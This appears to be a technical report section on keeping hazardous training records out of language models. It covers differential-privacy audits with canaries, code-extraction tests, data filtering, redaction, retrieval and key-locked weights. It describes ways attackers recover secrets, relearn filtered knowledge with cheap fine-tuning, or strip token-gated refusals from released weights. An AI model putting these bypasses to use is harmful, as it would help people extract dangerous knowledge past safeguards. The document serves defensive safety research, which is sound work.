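Some canaries are too strange for a model to learn. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, had a language model write emails at a high temperature, which makes it choose unlikely words more often. The emails were unusual enough to stand out but still resembled real text. After fine-tuning with LoRA, the team could detect and reconstruct them more easily than random tokens, real emails or template sentences filled with random personal details. The strangest emails were easiest to detect, and moderately unusual ones were easiest to reconstruct. The laboratory could write its canary documents this way and then insert the random codes.

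An audit can miss a serious problem if it uses the wrong type of canary. Mitchell and colleagues trained a model with a noise multiplier of only about 0.004, which gave a theoretical mu of roughly 13,000, too high for any meaningful guarantee. Audits with every older type of canary still estimated mu at below 1.35, and only the high-temperature canaries gave a higher estimate. The team calls a clean audit necessary but often insufficient.

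### Leaks that loss scores miss

Many audits measure the model's loss on a secret in its original context instead of trying to extract the secret. An unusually low loss suggests that the model has memorised it. Che and colleagues prove that this test can miss a secret that the model reveals in a different context, and can flag one that nobody can extract.

In one false alarm, a loss test separated a secret perfectly from unseen text, but the model gave almost equal probability to 256 candidates, and sixteen guesses found the secret in only one of sixteen trials. The opposite error, a leak that loss scores miss, required someone to control the training run or the way the model was served, so it is a greater concern for a customer who receives a model from someone else than for a laboratory that trains its own. In either case, a low loss score cannot replace attempts to extract the code with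 varied prompts.

### Equal epsilon, unequal leakage

The laboratory should test the exact model it plans to release, because models with the same epsilon can leak very different amounts. In one experiment in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on profiles of invented authors, using 60 combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in predicting unseen text, then asked each one which genre an author wrote in.

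At an epsilon of 8, some versions of the seven-billion-parameter model named the right genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others had learned little. The high scores do not contradict the privacy guarantee, because the team had expanded the data fourfold by paraphrasing and a genre is fairly easy to guess. In related tests, the differences grew with epsilon, dataset size and model size.

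A reassuring test result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another with different settings, even if the second has a smaller epsilon. The training programs also shuffled the data, while the privacy accounting assumed Poisson sampling, so the models' true guarantees may have differed more than the reported values did.

A standard audit did not identify the leakier models. The audit estimated a lower limit on each model's epsilon from its loss on planted and held-out canaries, but this estimate had a correlation of only −0.13 with actual leakage. It was much more closely related to how well the model predicted ordinary text.

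### Auditing the guarantee in one run

An audit can still expose errors in the training software. It calculates the smallest mu that could explain how well a tester distinguishes planted documents (canaries) from held-out ones. If the tester detects 75% of the planted documents and wrongly flags 25% of the held-out ones, mu must be at least about 1.35, before allowing for sampling error. A laboratory that claimed a mu of 1 would have to look for a mistake.

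Older audits require training the model many times, which is rarely practical for a language model. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes a newer approach that plants many independent canaries in a single run. The tester measures how strongly each canary's gradient appears in the training updates and uses that measurement to classify the canary as planted or held out. The paper proposes using the measurements themselves, which should follow a normal distribution, because reducing them to yes-or-no guesses discards information.

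One-run audits remain imprecise when the guarantee is strong. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) tested them on private image classifiers. At an epsilon of 10, designed canaries gave clearly higher estimates than random or mislabelled images. At an epsilon of 1, all estimates were close to zero. Results varied widely between runs throughout. Such an audit may catch a large error, but it cannot confirm that the true epsilon is as low as the laboratory claims.

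The score also depends on the strength of the attack. Marek and colleagues reached their average of 0.73 on unfamiliar text at an epsilon of 8 by using a comparison model that they had fine-tuned on similar data. A simpler attack that used the original base model for comparison scored only 0.51, barely better than guessing. Anyone can download the laboratory's base model and fine-tune it, so the laboratory should assume that attackers can build such a comparison model.

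### Measuring the rare capability

The laboratory can use the same canary documents to test what the model learned. For each document, it writes questions about the invented routine that nobody could answer without having read it, such as how to calibrate the fictional instrument after a cold start. It words the questions differently from the document so that the model has to do more than continue a familiar sentence. It discards any question that the base model, or a specialist who has not read the document, can answer.

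The questions should be open-ended, because a model could do well on multiple choice without being able to write out the routine. At a mu of 2, a model that has seen one document could score up to 91% on four-option questions but would almost never reproduce ten unpredictable steps in full. Graders should mark each step separately, because a partly correct routine may be useful or worthless, and they should not know which model wrote the answer.

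Perplexity is even less suitable because it averages over all the text. Suppose a test set of one million tokens includes 200 that specify a routine's settings. If the model's probability for each of those tokens falls from 90% to 1%, the model has lost the routine, but overall perplexity rises by only 0.09%. Perplexity can also understate a large loss even when it is measured on the relevant task. In Noor and colleagues' separate runs, private training at an epsilon of 5 raised LLaMA's perplexity from 1.07 to 1.38. On a task that asked for the personal details in a passage, the share of completely correct answers fell from 95% to 46%.

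The laboratory then gives the exam to four models:

- **The base model** shows what was possible before fine-tuning.
- **An ordinary fine-tuned model** shows how much a model can learn from the rare documents without privacy. It may also memorise real codes, so the laboratory should train it without the hazardous documents or keep it secure.
- **The private model** is the one the laboratory plans to release.
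- **A private model trained without the canary documents** shows what the rest of the corpus teaches. It should have the same settings as the release model.

The difference between the two private models measures what private training gained from the rare documents. Comparing the release model only with the base model would also count general improvements in vocabulary and format. Results vary between training runs, so the laboratory should train each version several times if possible.

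No published study appears to have measured both recovery and capability on the same rare records. Noor and colleagues tested recovery thoroughly, but their accuracy tasks contained none of the planted secrets. *ContinuousBench* (2026) comes close to measuring capability on rare records. It tests whether models can answer questions about recent news after private training and groups the questions by how often the underlying information appeared. Accuracy rose substantially with repetition but remained far below the level reached with ordinary training. The author profiles in *Empirical Privacy Variance* do not separate recovery from capability, because naming an author's genre counts as a leak but would also be the desired result if the genre were useful knowledge. A test for the laboratory needs separate scores for the code and the routine.

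### Reading the results

The numbers below are invented. They assume a mu of 2 for each document, 200 canary documents that appear once and 20 that appear ten times. Another 20 routines each appear in ten different documents, and each document has its own code.

| Measure | Base model | Ordinary training | Private training | Private training without canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes recovered, one copy | 0 of 200 | 24 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
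| Codes recovered, ten copies | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Open questions, routine in one document | 1% | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| Open questions, routine in ten documents | 1% | 85% | 40% | 2% |
| Four-option questions, routine in one document | 26% | 80% | 45% | 30% |
| Perplexity on ordinary documents | 14.0 | 9.0 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

The attack recovered codes after ordinary training, so its failure against the private model is some evidence that private training protects them. For codes with a single copy, 200 failures alone would be compatible with a recovery rate of up to 1.5%, but the privacy guarantee lowers that limit to 3 in 100,000. Codes with ten copies have a mu of 20, which is too high for a useful guarantee. The twenty failures on those codes are compatible with a recovery rate of up to 14%, so the laboratory should keep looking for missed copies.

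For routines that appear in one document, ordinary training raised the score by 58 percentage points, while private training raised it by 4, about 7% as much. With one question per document, the 4-point gain is the difference between 4 and 12 correct answers, which could partly be luck. The privacy guarantee would allow a score of up to 48%, so larger batches or a better base model might raise the score without loosening the privacy budget.

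Private training kept much more of the gain on routines that appeared in ten documents: 38 of a possible 83 points (46%). Each code still appeared only once. The laboratory could therefore try to find or write more documents about its real calibration routine.

The four-option questions overstate how much capability private training kept on the routines in single documents. By this measure it kept 15 of a possible 50 points, or 30%, but the model could seldom give the answer without seeing the options. Perplexity does not distinguish the two private models.

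## Deciding between private training and removing the records

A privately trained model has to behave almost like a model that never saw the hazardous document. If the laboratory knows which document is hazardous, it can delete the document and train a model that never saw it. This is the most serious objection to using differential privacy for dangerous material, and it is usually right for a single document that the laboratory has already identified. Private training is more useful when the laboratory cannot find every hazardous document, or when many of them teach the same harmless skill.

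### The argument for deletion

Deleting every document that contains a code reduces the code's mu to zero. An attacker with 1,000 guesses then has the baseline chance of 1 in 1.1 billion, compared with up to 3 in 100,000 after private training at a mu of 2. The laboratory can also train on the remaining documents without noise, so the model learns common material better.

Deleting the documents loses only what the model would have learned from them under private training, which may be very little. At a mu of 0.25, for example, one document can raise accuracy on a four-option question by at most 9 percentage points. In Ramesh and colleagues' GPT-J experiment, the model trained privately at an epsilon of 8 scored barely higher on new AI topics than the model trained without the new articles.

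With a looser privacy budget, the guarantee alone no longer shows that deleting records would have little effect on capability. At a mu of 2, deleting the only relevant document could lower the score on the same question by up to 66 percentage points. Models seldom learn that much from one document with current training methods, but better methods would increase the loss from deletion.

### Evidence from filtered models

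Researchers call large-scale deletion "data filtering". In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two specialist terms from a list. It discarded 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

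The filtered models scored near chance on questions about the removed subject when they had to judge each possible answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, but they acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks do not measure.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much training as safeguards added after pretraining withstood. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the later safeguards.

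Later tests on biological sequence models found that filtered knowledge was at least partly recoverable (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*; Wei, Siegel and Henderson, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*). Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone who already has suitable text and the skill to use it could reverse the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 in computing.

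The laboratory's codes are easier to protect by removing records than a whole scientific subject is. Someone can use published papers to train a subject back into the model, but the codes are random and appear only in the laboratory's own documents, so nobody can train them back in without already having them.

### Records that a filter misses

Deletion works only on the records that someone finds. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes removing medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights while trying to preserve their knowledge of biology. When the study added errors to the filter's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, but it also removes more harmless text and lowers general performance.

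They also warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through. GPT-2 was an early example, picking up some basic French from short phrases in English documents.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering with labels on only half of the data. It scored each model by how much ordinary training would give the same performance on the unwanted subjects, with 1 equivalent to training on everything. Filtering scored 0.85, so it removed little. A method that directs labelled examples of each subject into a separate, removable part of the network scored 0.60, probably because similar unlabelled examples mostly update that part too once it has specialised. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar advantage over filtering when some labels are wrong.

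The best argument for private training over deletion is that it needs no labels. It limits the influence of every document, including those that nobody has recognised as hazardous. If a filter misses a code that appears in one document, private training still limits the chance of recovering it. After ordinary training, which sets no such limit, Noor and colleagues recovered some secrets that had appeared only once. But a missed code that appears in several documents has less protection, because the laboratory cannot group documents that share a code it has not noticed.

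Deletion also harms the model's capabilities when many hazardous documents contain the same harmless routine. Private training can teach the model the routine from all of them while protecting each document's separate code, whereas deleting them all would leave the model guessing again. This favours private training only if the laboratory cannot separate the codes from the routine.

### Redacting the dangerous value

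Redaction removes the code and keeps the rest of the document. If the laboratory replaces every mention of a random code with a placeholder, the trained model contains no information about the code, and the laboratory can teach it the calibration routine without adding noise. For a document the laboratory has already identified, redaction is better than deletion or private training.

Rathi and Radford provide the closest evidence, although they removed a subject instead of single values. Filtering individual medical tokens reduced medical knowledge as much as dropping whole documents did, with less damage to knowledge of biology. At their largest model size, an unfiltered model needed about one 7,000th of the computing to match the token-filtered model's performance on medical text, and about one 30th to match the document-filtered model's.

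In one version tested, the model still read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced the tokens. The laboratory should use the placeholder, because a visible code could still affect what the model learns about the words that follow it.

Redaction is less reliable for real parameters because the surrounding text may reveal them. For example, the text may compare a redacted temperature with a known melting point. If the danger lies in the sequence of steps, removing that sequence may leave nothing useful.

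### Keeping the records in a retrieval system

The laboratory can also leave hazardous documents out of training and store them in a database. When an authorised employee asks a question, software finds the relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest such a database for trusted users. It could work because, in their experiments, filtered models answered questions about the removed subject well when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

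A retrieval system can supply a rare routine that private training would barely teach. It can also give exact settings, because the model reads them from the document instead of recalling them. But people outside the laboratory do not get the routine, even if it is harmless.

The software should check permissions before a document reaches the model. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) points out that language models often use all the information available to them, regardless of who may see it. Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models*, trained models to follow a company's access rules and improved their performance by up to 21.7%. But this training gives weaker protection than never showing the model the document. The system must also establish who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues for verifying users so that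 a provider can answer professionals and refuse others who ask the same question.

### Models that restrict their own knowledge

Other methods put the dangerous knowledge in the model and restrict its use. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) placed a special token before hazardous sentences during continued pretraining. They then trained the model to answer hazardous questions when the token preceded the answer and to refuse them when it was absent. An operator could reserve the token for authorised callers.

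Without the token, a model with 14 billion weights answered 17.9% of the hazardous questions correctly, compared with 79.2% before this training. Its score on a set of biology and general knowledge questions fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training reduced correct hazardous answers to 1.9%, but it lowered the biology and general knowledge score to 47.9% because the model also refused many harmless questions.

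Lee and colleagues assume that outsiders never hold the weights. If the weights were released, anyone could supply the token or train the refusals away. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) limits how much of the network each request can use. This approach has the same weakness because the full weights still contain the knowledge.

A laboratory that plans a release can instead keep part of the model private. Roland and colleagues suggest removing the parts that hold dangerous subjects before publishing the rest. In their main method, however, hazardous text also updated the shared weights about half the time, so a code could leave a trace in the published model. They also tested separate LoRA adapters on a frozen model, which suits the laboratory better because training the adapter on hazardous documents cannot change the frozen weights. Staff could use the adapter internally,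 and the laboratory could release the model without it. Any hazardous document the laboratory failed to identify would still be in the public model's training data.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to publish all of a model's weights but lock some knowledge with a secret key, which specifies how to rearrange about 5% of the weights. A model with 180 million weights recalled all 400 invented biographies with the key and none without it. Fine-tuning the public version on half of the biographies did not reveal the others, and random portions of the key were almost useless until they covered more than 90% of it.

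These results come from small models and a few kinds of attack, and El Feghali and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. The weights also contained some signs of which parts the key rearranges. If the key leaked, the laboratory could not replace it in copies that people had already downloaded.

| Approach | What the public weights contain | Protection after release |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The document's other lessons | Lasting, if the laboratory found every mention |
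| Retrieval | Nothing from the stored documents | Lasting, while the database stays private |
| Private adapter on a frozen model | Nothing from the adapter's documents | Lasting, while the adapter stays private |
| Secret key | The locked knowledge | Depends on the key and has no formal guarantee |
| Special token or limits on each request | The restricted knowledge | None that the laboratory can rely on |
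| Private training | A limited trace of each document | The limit set by mu still holds |

### Dangers that remain after private training

Differential privacy cannot stop someone from teaching a released model the same subject from public sources. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) studied this kind of relearning in models with up to one billion weights. They removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content, then fine-tuned the models on public medical papers. The largest model needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model.

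Training that worsened the model's predictions of medical text during pretraining raised this to about 2.1 million tokens, which is 20 times as much but still a small amount of text. The experiment measured how well the models predicted text on average, which can improve through vocabulary and style alone, so it does not show that they relearned particular facts. This may partly explain why O'Brien and colleagues found much greater resistance when they tested knowledge with questions.

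Differential privacy also cannot prevent a model or its user from working out a danger from harmless facts. Fazlija and colleagues prove that no method can remove the advantage that comes from correlations between known facts and a secret. For example, someone who knows an employee's job title may be able to guess their salary. They measure the advantage as

(chance of a correct guess − 1/G) / (1 − 1/G),

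where G is the number of possible values. Suppose a dangerous temperature has twenty possible values, and harmless documents about the material and the equipment make one of them 60% likely. An attacker who always chooses the most likely value has an advantage of 0.58, which is 58% of the way from random guessing to certainty. Reducing mu for the hazardous document does not change this, and neither does deleting it. The laboratory would have to restrict some of the harmless documents as well, or not release the model.

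### A combined plan

Suppose 100 of the laboratory's 100,000 documents are hazardous, each with its own code, and a filter catches 95 of them. The table shows the chance that an attacker recovers at least one code. The figures for ordinary training are based on the assumption that each code leaks independently with a probability of 7%, the rate that Noor and colleagues measured for Gemma-2 in their separate runs. The figures for private training are upper limits for 1,000 guesses per code.

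| Training | No filter | Filter catches 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 30% |
| Private, mu = 2, one copy of each code | 0.3% | 0.015% |
| Private, mu = 2, two copies of each code | No useful limit | 11% |

The filter and private training work best together because the filter reduces the number of codes at risk and private training limits the risk from those that remain.

1. **Set the filter to catch too much.** If it also flags 2% of the harmless documents, staff will have about 2,100 documents to review, of which 95 are hazardous. The filter should judge each document separately against a fixed threshold. The laboratory should train it on examples without the codes, so that the codes do not affect which other documents stay in the corpus.
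2. **Review the flagged documents.** Staff return the harmless ones to the corpus and redact those that contain both a code and a useful routine. They move the remaining hazardous documents, along with the unredacted originals, to the retrieval system.
3. **Estimate how many the filter missed.** The laboratory can add invented hazardous documents before filtering and count how many it catches. Catching 190 of 200 would suggest a true rate between about 91% and 98%, but real documents may be harder to recognise.
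4. **Choose the privacy budget.** If the filter misses each document independently with a probability of 5%, there is only about a 1% chance that it misses more than ten. Allowing for ten missed codes, each with a possible second copy, and a total risk of 1% gives a mu of 1.46.
5. **Train privately on the remaining documents.** The laboratory can first use ordinary training on documents that it has already published or carefully checked. This teaches the model much of the common material without noise or any cost to the privacy budget.
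6. **Test the finished model** for recovery and for the rare capability before release.

At a mu of 1.46, a single document could still raise accuracy on a four-option question from 25% to as much as 78%. In practice, redaction is more likely to preserve the calibration routine.

The plan has a substantial drawback because noise affects everything the model learns in the private stage, even if the filter missed only a few documents. If staff can read the whole corpus and are confident they have found every code, ordinary training on the redacted corpus is better.

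### Choosing a method

The table below applies when the dangerous details are unrelated to one another and the base model lacks the capability. If the base model already has it, the laboratory can delete the hazardous documents with little loss.

| Can the laboratory identify all the hazardous records? | How many records support the capability? | Will it release the weights? | Suggested approach |
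|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | One | Yes | Redact the dangerous value and train normally. If that is impossible, delete the record and accept the loss. |
| Yes | One | No | Keep the record in an access-controlled retrieval system. |
| Yes | Many | Yes | Redact every dangerous value and train normally. If the details are too scattered to redact, train privately. |
| Yes | Many | No | Train normally on redacted records, and give authorised staff the originals through retrieval or a private adapter. |
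| No | One | Yes | Filter, then train privately. Write harmless documents about the capability, because the model may not learn it otherwise. |
| No | One | No | Filter, and use retrieval for the capability. Train privately if people without clearance can query the model. |
| No | Many | Yes | Filter, then train privately. This is the strongest case for differential privacy. |
| No | Many | No | Filter, then train privately if people without clearance can query the model. Otherwise, train normally and restrict access. |
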